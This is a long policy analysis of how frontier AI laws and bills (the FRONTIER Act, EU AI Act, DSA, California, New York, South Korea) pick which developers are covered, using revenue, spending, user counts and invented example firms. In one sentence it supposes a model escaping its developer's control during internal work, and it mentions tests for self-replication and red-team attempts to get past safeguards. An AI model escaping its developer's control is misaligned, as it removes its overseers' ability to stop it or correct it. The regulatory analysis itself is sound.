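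| Tier | Gross revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration, and regular reports on risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

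Even the lowest tier would be stricter than its state equivalent in some respects. The theft of model weights would count as a reportable incident even if it harmed no one. Any frontier developer that broke the rules on transparency or incidents could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, whereas New York can fine only large frontier developers.

The revenue condition for "large", $50 million over three years, averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure. Most developers with substantial sales would meet it, so the spending condition mostly determines which developers count as large. A billion dollars over three years averages $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be "very large".

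#### Why a laboratory without revenue stays in the lowest tier

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $6 billion in three years, six times the spending threshold, would stay in the lowest tier if it sold nothing.

*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the bill as a fix for the Ilya loophole, because the lowest tier has no revenue minimum. It also says the spending test covers laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. That is true of a laboratory with $60 million in revenue, but not of one with no revenue. If a laboratory with no revenue also never deployed its model, it would owe no transparency report, and its only duty would be to report incidents.

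The same problem appears at the threshold for very large developers. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large but not very large. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only the licensed verification organisations would have a duty to refer such a danger to the Secretary, and they would monitor only very large developers.

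The revenue condition is hard to justify for the large tier. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit, and its lack of sales doesn't make its model safer. The condition might be meant to protect non-profits, but a non-profit with that budget can also pay for an audit.

#### What counts as AI spending

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how a company treats them in its accounts. If a developer buys $900 million of chips for training, it can't reduce the figure by spreading the cost over five years, as it would in its accounts.

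The list doesn't mention running finished models for customers. A company that uses one data centre for both training models and serving customers would have to decide how much of the cost is "attributable" to development. If the centre cost $1.6 billion and the company assigned half of that to training, it would report $800 million. If it assigned two-thirds, it would report nearly $1.1 billion and pass the threshold.

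Spending on any kind of AI counts, including work unrelated to frontier models. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software and then trained one frontier model would count as large. But the test would understate the resources behind a model if its developer used a government supercomputer for free, and might do the same if an investor donated computing time. If the investor received shares in return, the two sides could argue over whether the developer had "paid" for it.

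#### Monthly testing and the affiliate definition

Companies would apply the test on the first day of each month, which would largely remove the delay in the state laws. The fast-growing start-up earned $100 million in January 2027 and had already spent $1.2 billion, so it would count as large on February 1, eleven months earlier than in California. If the bill had been in force for at least a year by then, the company would have 90 days, until early May, to publish its framework and hire an auditor.

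Because of the 36-month window, a company that spent $1.5 billion in one year and then stopped would also stay above the spending threshold for about two more years. This is sensible if the company still has the model, but it would burden a company that had left the business.

The bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. If a parent had $3 billion in revenue and a laboratory it owned directly had none, the laboratory could argue that it had no affiliate and so did not meet the revenue condition. A court might reject a reading that excludes the most common kind of affiliate, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

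### The four developers under four tests

The table shows how four tests would apply on July 1, 2027, if each were in force. It assumes that every developer except the supermarket group has spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

| Developer | States' revenue test | New York's original spending test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | FRONTIER Act, "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
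| Laboratory without sales | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supermarket group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public research institute | Only if grants count | Yes | No | Only if grants count |
| Fast-growing start-up | Not until January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both tests based on spending alone cover the laboratory, but the two with a revenue condition do not. New York's original test also covers the institute, which spends half as much each year as Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger requires. The supermarket group counts as large only under the state laws. Whether the other tests should cover it too depends on whether one cares more about its single powerful model or its small AI budget.

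### The earlier draft and the revised bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, seven weeks before they introduced the bill. Under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, the lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. ArcaMax reports that the threshold for large developers was $500 million in the previous calendar year, the same as in the states.

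A laboratory without sales would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer under the draft, including any duty to report a disaster. The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If so, the laboratory could have lost its basic state duties without gaining any federal ones.

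The July bill closed that gap by removing the revenue minimum from the lowest tier, but it would still have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The supermarket group would probably no longer have had to publish a safety framework, because it counts as large under California's test but not under the federal one.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the new version does not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The revenue and spending figures given here come from the July version. If a revised bill kept those tiers and left state law in place, the supermarket group would still have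 to publish a framework under California law, and the start-up would have to publish one under federal law months before California required it. The laboratory without sales would still not have to publish one under either law.

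## User counts as triggers

A law that counted users would cover a company that gave its chatbot away to millions of people, even if it had no revenue. The EU, California and South Korea have laws with user thresholds, though mostly for duties that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Reach and capability

A user count measures how many people a service can affect. Some harms grow roughly in proportion to it. If a chatbot gives one user in a thousand a wrong answer about how to vote, it misleads 50 people when it has 50,000 users and 45,000 people when it has 45 million. The same is true of a chatbot that harms a small share of the teenagers who talk to it, or a slightly biased model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants. None of these models has to be especially capable. *DSA Recital 76*, from the EU's Digital Services Act, similarly argues that a service's risks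 may have a disproportionate impact once it reaches a significant share of the population.

The US state laws address harms that can occur even when a model has few or no outside users. One person with expert-level help from a model could release a pathogen, and a model that escapes its developer's control during internal work may have no outside users.

The number of users still has some bearing on misuse. Suppose one person in ten million has both the intent and the skill to use a model's help with a weapon. A service with a million randomly chosen users would have about a 10% chance of including such a person, and one with 100 million almost certainly would. But attackers aren't spread randomly across services, because someone planning an attack would look for the most capable model they could get help from, even if hardly anyone else used it.

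Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, but its effect on the market can come either from a model's reach or from harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

### The EU's 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the European Commission designates them. At least every six months, each service must publish its average monthly user count for the previous six months.

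The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The company must assess and reduce risks from illegal content, and risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also list independent audits and data access for outside researchers among these duties. Most of these risks grow with reach. Risks to public security might include help with cyberattacks or weapons, but a higher user count is not evidence that ChatGPT is better at such help than a rival with fewer users.

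OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's web search for the six months to September 30, 2026. The figure excludes people whose chats don't trigger a web search.

It is less clear whether the duties also stop at search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two, and think the chat function might be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If Stan is right, a user count would have brought ChatGPT under the law but left out the long conversations that many parents worry about.

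### Business users and media generators

The AI Act has a much lower figure, but it applies only when the Commission is deciding whether to designate an individual model. As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The next criterion, the number of registered end-users, has no threshold. A mediocre model that drafts invoices could easily reach 10,000 business users, but this would meet only one of several criteria and impose no duty by itself.

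California's AI Transparency Act attaches duties directly to a user count. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, it covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is available to the public in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The definition does not specify where those users must be, so the natural reading is that users anywhere count, whereas the DSA counts only people in the EU.

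The first duties became operative on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that a provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates, offer users a visible label, and supply a tool that checks whether a file came from that system. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Large online platforms have a separate threshold of 2 million monthly users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including authorisation requirements enters into force*, and their duties begin in January 2027.

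A user threshold suits this law better than it would suit a law on weapons, because a popular generator can put large numbers of convincing fakes online. But the threshold counts the people who make the fakes, not those who see them, and a tool with 10,000 users could produce a video that 20 million people watch.

The one-million threshold may no longer be law. The bill SB 1000 would remove it for AI providers and would take effect immediately if enacted. As of August 10, the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly.

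### South Korea's separate triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree, in force since January 22, 2026, use different triggers for different duties. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, large-scale advanced systems may need risk assessment and mitigation if they meet criteria such as training compute above 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The number of users is not among the criteria the agency lists.

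It matters instead for whether a foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative. A company must do so if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea, measured over the last three months of the previous year.

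The representative answers government inquiries and handles safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about $21,000), but the government is generally deferring fines for at least the first year.

The number of local users is a sensible trigger for this duty. If a million Koreans use a service every day, officials need someone they can contact about it, regardless of how capable the model is.

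### Who counts as a user

The DSA has the most developed counting rules, but they leave much unresolved. Prighter's *Recital 77*, the law's explanation of the count, states that providers should count each person once where possible, even if that person uses both a website and an app, but that the law does not require them to track individuals. The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) adds that the law does not permit tracking for this purpose either.

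People who are not logged in also count, and without tracking them a provider can hardly tell that a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. Google warns in its report that one person may appear many times, through several accounts or devices, and that adding its signed-in and signed-out counts would overstate the total further. X gives a separate figure for logged-out guests. Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement* (2023) found no clear rule for people who hide their location with a VPN.

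Many people use a model through another company's product. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's model, 20 million people might use the model without visiting the developer's website. The AI Act's criterion counts the bank as one registered business user. California's definition refers to the users of a "system", which could include the bank's customers, but the developer may not know how many there are.

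The developer of an open-weight model may see only how many times it is downloaded. One company can download a model once and serve a million people, while an engineer's automated test can download the same file 500 times. Businesses that run the model on their own computers don't have to register with anyone, so a very popular open model might have no registered business users.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, fit the rules even less well. Providers may exclude bots from the count if they can identify them without further tracking, but an automated agent may be acting for a real person. If someone asks an agent to compare insurance policies and it sends 40 queries to a search service, the service could plausibly count 40 users, one or none. The DSA counts a person as a search engine's user only if they submit a query and are exposed to the results, and the agent's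 owner may see only its recommendation. As people delegate more work to agents, a service could become more influential while its official user count fell.

The DSA counts users separately for each of a company's services, but DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* (2022) found it unclear when a platform should combine the counts. A developer with 30 million users of a chatbot and 30 million different users of an image generator is above the 45 million threshold only if the two count as one service.

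### One service on both sides of the line

Suppose an AI search engine has 36 million signed-in users in the EU in an average month. It also records searches from 24 million signed-out browsers. Those browsers belong to 12 million people, who use two each, and half of these people are also among the signed-in users. The signed-out searches therefore add only 6 million people.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Users | At least 45 million? |
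|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in users only | 36 million | 36 million | No |
| Signed-in users plus signed-out browsers | 36 million + 24 million | 60 million | Yes |
| Each person once | 36 million + 6 million | 42 million | No |

Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant technology companies, signed-in data are preferred where they exist because they are the least likely to count the same person twice, according to Prighter's *Annex B*. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), providers must count signed-out users too. A company whose correct DSA figure is 42 million might have to publish 60 million, because it would struggle to prove the lower figure without tracking people.

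The EU's General Court has accepted that kind of error. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the court thought overestimates did no harm, because designation depends on a threshold and not the exact number, whereas underestimates would defeat the law's purpose. That is reasonable for a service with 185 million users but hard on one with 42 million, which would face audits and risk assessments only because duplicate browsers pushed its count over the threshold.

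A real dispute over the DSA's count involved an even wider gap. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells both its own goods and those of outside sellers, and only the outside sales make it a "platform". It put its users at around 30 million, based on the value of those sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. The General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the outside sellers' listings, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando appealed in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* records.

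Chatbots that sometimes search the web raise the same problem. If an assistant has 70 million users and the developer can show from its records that only 38 million of them used search, the assistant is below the threshold. If the developer has no such records, the Commission could use the Zalando ruling to argue that all 70 million count. The developer could also lower its count by having the model answer more questions from memory, which would make the answers less reliable without making the service smaller.

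In separate cases brought by Meta and TikTok, the General Court held that the Commission must adopt a single counting method and gave it a year, until September 2026. The Commission appealed. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026), published in August, said that the lack of a clear method could still determine whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold.

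### When the count arrives

A model has no users before its release, so a user count cannot trigger a duty to test it beforehand. The duties can also start long after release. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports an average of 11.2 million users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. On October 22, 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

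The Commission also had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, so the user count alone did not settle the matter. A spokesman told reporters that it had to assess language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but took until the end of August. By then the published count was 159.1 million, Search Engine Journal reported. The additional duties will begin more than 14 months after OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold. The Commission may decide faster on later chatbots now that it has dealt with one, but the six-month average will still cause some delay.

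A legislature could ask developers to forecast their users before release, but forecasts would be unreliable for a product that can almost triple its audience between reports, as ChatGPT search did in 2025. It could also require a company whose existing service has enough users to test the next model it plans to put into that service. That rule would work for OpenAI, whose new models can reach a huge audience on their first day, but it would not cover a new company's first model or a model that a developer uses only internally, which may never have a user count.

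## Combined triggers tested on six developers

No single trigger separates dangerous developers from harmless ones very well, so legislators often combine several. A law can cover only developers that meet both of two conditions, or any developer that meets either one. It can also add duties as a developer meets more conditions.

### How "and" and "or" change the errors

Suppose there are 100 dangerous developers and 1,000 harmless ones. A compute test covers 80 of the dangerous developers and 100 of the harmless ones, while a revenue test covers 70 and 200. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

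| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Revenue alone | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| Compute and revenue | 56 | 44 | 20 |
| Compute or revenue | 94 | 6 | 280 |

Requiring both conditions spares most of the harmless developers but misses any dangerous one that doesn't meet both. Accepting either condition leaves only six dangerous developers outside the law but produces 280 false alarms.

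In practice, the tests' errors are not independent, because a start-up that trains its model with little compute usually has little revenue as well. If the revenue test missed the same 20 dangerous developers as the compute test, plus ten others, a rule triggered by either condition would cover 80 dangerous developers, no more than compute alone. A second condition is most useful in an "or" rule when it measures something quite different from the first.

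Tiers reduce the effect of requiring two conditions together, because a developer that meets only one drops to a lower tier and keeps some duties. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with three tiers, each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that falls short of a higher tier therefore avoids only the duties which that tier adds.

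A middle tier is useful only if some developers fall into it. The bill's June predecessor required $50 million in revenue for its lowest tier and $500 million for the next. The blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* says that under those thresholds "basically everyone is either a 'large' or nothing".

### Where the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts fit

Two newer federal proposals are hard to classify because their sponsors describe the duties more precisely than the trigger. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" but gives no figure for compute, revenue or power. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His news release, carried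 by Targeted News Service, describes the act's subject as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues compare both proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act and do not mention a coverage threshold for any of the three.

The rules for covered models are clearer. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Both therefore combine some initial definition of a frontier or advanced model with a judgement about each model.

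The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so a compute figure could limit what a covered company may do as well as determine which companies are covered.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; only California's is in force | Compute for the basic duties; compute **and** revenue for the heavier ones |
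| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | In force | High-impact capabilities, which the Commission presumes above 10^25 FLOP unless the developer rebuts this, **or** designation |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Unpassed bill, since revised | Compute for the lowest tier; compute **and** revenue **and** AI spending for the two higher ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A "frontier" model, with no published figure in the sponsors' announcement; then government tests and standards |
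| MONITOR Act | Unpassed bill | An advanced model; then approval before release |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act may already be out of date. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19 and said the full text would follow.

### Six invented developers

The six developers below and their figures are invented. "Dangerous" means the model could give an attacker serious help with one of the catastrophes in the US state laws.

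| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | AI spending over 36 months | Data centre | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $25 billion | Owns 400 MW | Yes |
| Laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Rents 60 MW from the landlord | Yes |
| Open-weight developer | 5 × 10^25 | $700 million | $1.5 billion | Owns 30 MW | Yes |
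| Conglomerate | Adds 2 × 10^24 to another firm's model of 3 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $80 million | Owns 25 MW | No |
| Maker of a distilled model | 3 × 10^24 | $5 million | $10 million | Rents 5 MW | Yes |
| Landlord | None | $900 million | None | Owns 300 MW | No |

The laboratory without revenue uses its model only internally. The other four AI developers offer theirs in Europe and in all three states. The conglomerate's model was harmless before the fine-tuning and still is. Most of the company's data centre handles orders and payroll. The distilled model cost about $2 million to train at the 2024 price used earlier.

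The next table assumes that it is July 2028, when every duty in the three state laws will have begun, and that Congress has enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version would displace much of what the state column lists, so the state and FRONTIER Act columns show alternatives. The last column applies the hypothetical rule discussed earlier, under which whoever owns or operates a site above 20 MW must assess the catastrophic risks of the models inside. Neither federal bill with a 20 MW threshold contains this duty.

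| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | 20 MW site rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | Large developer: safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports; audits in Illinois | Systemic risk: notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks | Very large: framework, audit, reports and continuing outside assessment | Must assess |
| Laboratory without revenue | Basic tier: report incidents, make no false statements | No duties while it keeps the model off the EU market; **unclear** when it starts planning a sale | Lowest tier: report incidents; **unclear** whether an internal model counts | No duty |
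| Open-weight developer | None | Systemic risk, unless it rebuts the presumption | None | Must assess |
| Conglomerate | **Unclear:** probably none, otherwise all the duties of a large developer | No systemic-risk duties, because it is far below the one-third mark | **Unclear:** probably none, otherwise the lowest tier | Must assess |
| Maker of a distilled model | None | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; systemic risk if its capabilities are high-impact or the Commission designates it | None | No duty |
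| Landlord | None | None | None | Must assess its tenants' models |

#### The unclear entries

The conglomerate's position depends on whose compute counts. It used only 2 × 10^24 operations itself, but the fine-tuned model took 3.02 × 10^26 in total.

If a court counted the total, the conglomerate would skip the basic tier and become a large frontier developer because of its $40 billion in sales. It would then need the same framework and Illinois audit as the established laboratory. The FRONTIER Act is similarly unclear about fine-tuning, but its spending condition would keep the conglomerate in the lowest tier because the company has spent only $80 million on AI. Misreading the compute condition would therefore have greater consequences under the state revenue condition than under the Act's spending condition.

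For the laboratory without revenue, the uncertainty in the FRONTIER Act comes from the definition of a foundation model. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". This probably includes a model the laboratory has shown to nobody, although the laboratory could argue that such a model is neither made available nor used in commerce. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier developer's internal use of a frontier model, and that power would be almost pointless if the definition left out internal models.

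In Europe, it is unclear when the two-week notification period would start for the same laboratory. The period starts once a developer knows its model will have high-impact capabilities, but the Act regulates models that companies place on the market. A laboratory that has trained a powerful model and is still deciding whether to sell it in Europe could plausibly argue that the period has not begun.

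### Which developers each design gets wrong

| Design | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers caught |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, basic tier | Open-weight developer; maker of the distilled model | Perhaps the conglomerate |
| State laws, large tier | Both of those, and the laboratory without revenue | Perhaps the conglomerate |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Laboratory without revenue; perhaps the maker of the distilled model | None |
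| FRONTIER Act, large and very large tiers | Laboratory without revenue; open-weight developer; maker of the distilled model | None |
| 20 MW site rule | Laboratory without revenue; maker of the distilled model | Conglomerate; landlord |

The EU design does best on these six developers. Its lower threshold covers the open-weight developer, and the Commission could use its designation power to cover the distilled model. But the sample is biased in the EU design's favor because it includes no harmless model trained with, say, 2 × 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model would have to go through notification and rebuttal in Europe but would have no duties under the state laws.

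The open-weight developer might also avoid the EU tier by showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. Such a model may still help attackers, so a standard based on relative capability can exempt dangerous developers as well as harmless ones.

The site rule covers two of the four dangerous developers, but only because they own their data centres. It covers the laboratory that has no revenue indirectly, through the owner of the data centre it rents. California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with such owners more sensibly. CSIS notes that it covered computing providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers.

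The laboratory without revenue stays in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier despite spending twice what the large tier requires. Changing "and" to "or" between the bill's revenue and spending conditions would move the laboratory into the large tier. But if fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model, that change would also bring in the conglomerate, whose sales far exceed $50 million. Deleting the revenue condition works better because the laboratory would then count as large but the conglomerate would not.

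A bolder change would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months. This would add the open-weight developer and still exclude all the harmless cases. Outside this sample, the rule would also cover carmakers with large self-driving programmes and others who never intend to build a general-purpose model. Legislators could exclude most of them by also requiring a foundation model trained with some minimum amount of compute, such as 10^25 operations.

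No reasonable combination of these measures catches the distilled model. A law would need a threshold below 3 × 10^24 operations or $10 million in spending to reach its maker, and a great many harmless developers exceed one or the other. Some laws avoid this problem by having no size threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. That law would probably cover the distilled model, but it is sensible to bind every developer only when the duty is this light.

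### Adding capability tests as a second stage

Heim and Koessler advised using training compute to select which models to examine, then basing the safeguards on the results. Two-stage laws of this kind can differ in who does the testing and what follows from the result.

**Compulsory tests without a pass mark.** In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes participation as mandatory for any developer above the bill's compute threshold, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives as 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the programme asked for, including code, training data and model weights. The tests would include classified evaluations, and testers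 would also try to get past a model's safeguards using methods at least as strong as those of real attackers. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

According to that summary, a developer must take part before deploying its model, but the model does not have to achieve a particular result. The bill, which has not passed, leaves the consequences of the results to be decided later. In Congress.wiki's copy, a plan for permanent oversight must summarise what the tests found about matters such as weapons, self-replication and automated AI development, and recommend standards, certification and licensing rules based on those findings. This is a cautious way to start if nobody yet knows what result to require.

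**Emergency orders.** The FRONTIER Act's second stage applies only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend that model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

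However, the Secretary needs some reason to look into a developer. The established laboratory's verification organisation would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger. For the laboratory without revenue, the Secretary would depend on the company's own incident reports or a whistleblower.

The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts come closest to setting a standard that every covered model must meet, since officials could block a model before it went into use. The laboratory without revenue never releases its models, so it would never need the release approval that the MONITOR Act requires. The SAFE AI Act matters more for this laboratory because it would also require testing before internal deployment.

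A second stage would help the conglomerate, because evaluators could compare its fine-tuned model with the original, find nothing new and release the company from further duties. But only models that exceed the first-stage threshold reach the second stage, so with a threshold of 10^26, no one would test the open-weight model or the distilled one. Adding a test to a threshold is an "and" condition, so it removes false alarms but cannot catch a developer that the threshold missed.

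A legislature that wants tests to catch more dangerous models has to lower the first threshold. Suppose 210 new models a year pass 10^24 operations, and ten of them are dangerous, including four above 10^26. Testing can find at most four of the dangerous models if the threshold is 10^26, but it can in principle find all ten if the threshold is 10^24. At the lower threshold, tests that detect nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flag one in 20 harmless models will flag nine dangerous models and ten harmless ones. More than half of the flagged models would be harmless, even though the tests are fairly accurate, because harmless models are so much more common.

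At $500,000 a test, examining all 210 models would cost $105 million a year. An automated screen at $10,000 a model would cost $2.1 million, and if it passed 40 models on to the full test, testing those would cost another $20 million. However, screening first would miss more dangerous models. If the screen, like the full test, detects nine dangerous models in ten, the two steps together would find only about eight in ten.

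The first stage would still have to trigger any duties that apply during training, such as securing a model's weights, though the second stage could adjust them later.

### Naming the companies

A government could also drop measurable triggers and list the companies it wants to cover. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 in effect does this, because its commitments apply to the companies that signed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an accord on frontier model safety and groups it with other voluntary measures by the industry and the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

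A list of named developers is quick to draw up and makes clear who is covered. Nobody has to count operations or decide whether a grant is revenue. The list can include a laboratory with no sales and leave out a conglomerate that has only fine-tuned someone else's model. It may also miss few developers while there are very few at the frontier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, as saying that it focuses on a "handful of companies". If he is right, legislators could name those companies and get almost the same result for the top tier.

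A voluntary list records only who agreed to sign. The six companies that Reuters names include Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five developers with federal evaluation agreements in June, but exclude Microsoft, which was. These differences may have good explanations, but they do not come from any published measure of risk. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation must require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

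Of the six invented developers, a list of named companies would almost certainly include the established laboratory. It would include the laboratory without revenue only if officials knew about it and thought it mattered, which is likely if its founder is famous and less likely if its team is unknown. The list might omit the open-weight developer if that company were abroad and had no reason to sign. It would omit the maker of the distilled model, because hardly anyone would have heard of that company before its model spread. A list can also become outdated when a named company moves its research into a new subsidiary or its best researchers leave to start a competitor.

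When officials choose which companies to cover, their choices can also be hard for outsiders to check. The Trump administration already reviews advanced models before release. It had not published its framework for these reviews when Conner (2026) examined it in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, and one of his open questions was which models it covered. A company outside such a system cannot tell how close it is to being included, and the public cannot tell whether officials have spared a favoured firm.

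Designation under the EU AI Act keeps some of the advantages of a list and reduces this problem. The Commission can name an individual model, but it must apply published criteria, and the numerical presumption still covers models that nobody has named. An American version could keep 10^26 as the ordinary test and let officials add a developer whose model had shown dangerous capabilities in testing. The law could then reach the open-weight developer and the maker of the distilled model without covering every company of their size. For open weights, this would work only if officials tested the model before its release, because a later designation cannot recall the copies.

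## Who can change a threshold, and in which direction

A designation power lets officials deal with one model at a time, but the general threshold stays where legislators set it as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

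### How a fixed number drifts

For its projection, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run expected each year from spending on hardware, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the central scenario, that run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then distributes other models below the largest one in the pattern seen between 2010 and 2024, when a few were near the top and many were far below. Finally, it assumes that the number of notable models published each year grows by 18%, and counts how many pass a given threshold.

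| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even in the conservative scenario, the count would rise sixfold in three years.

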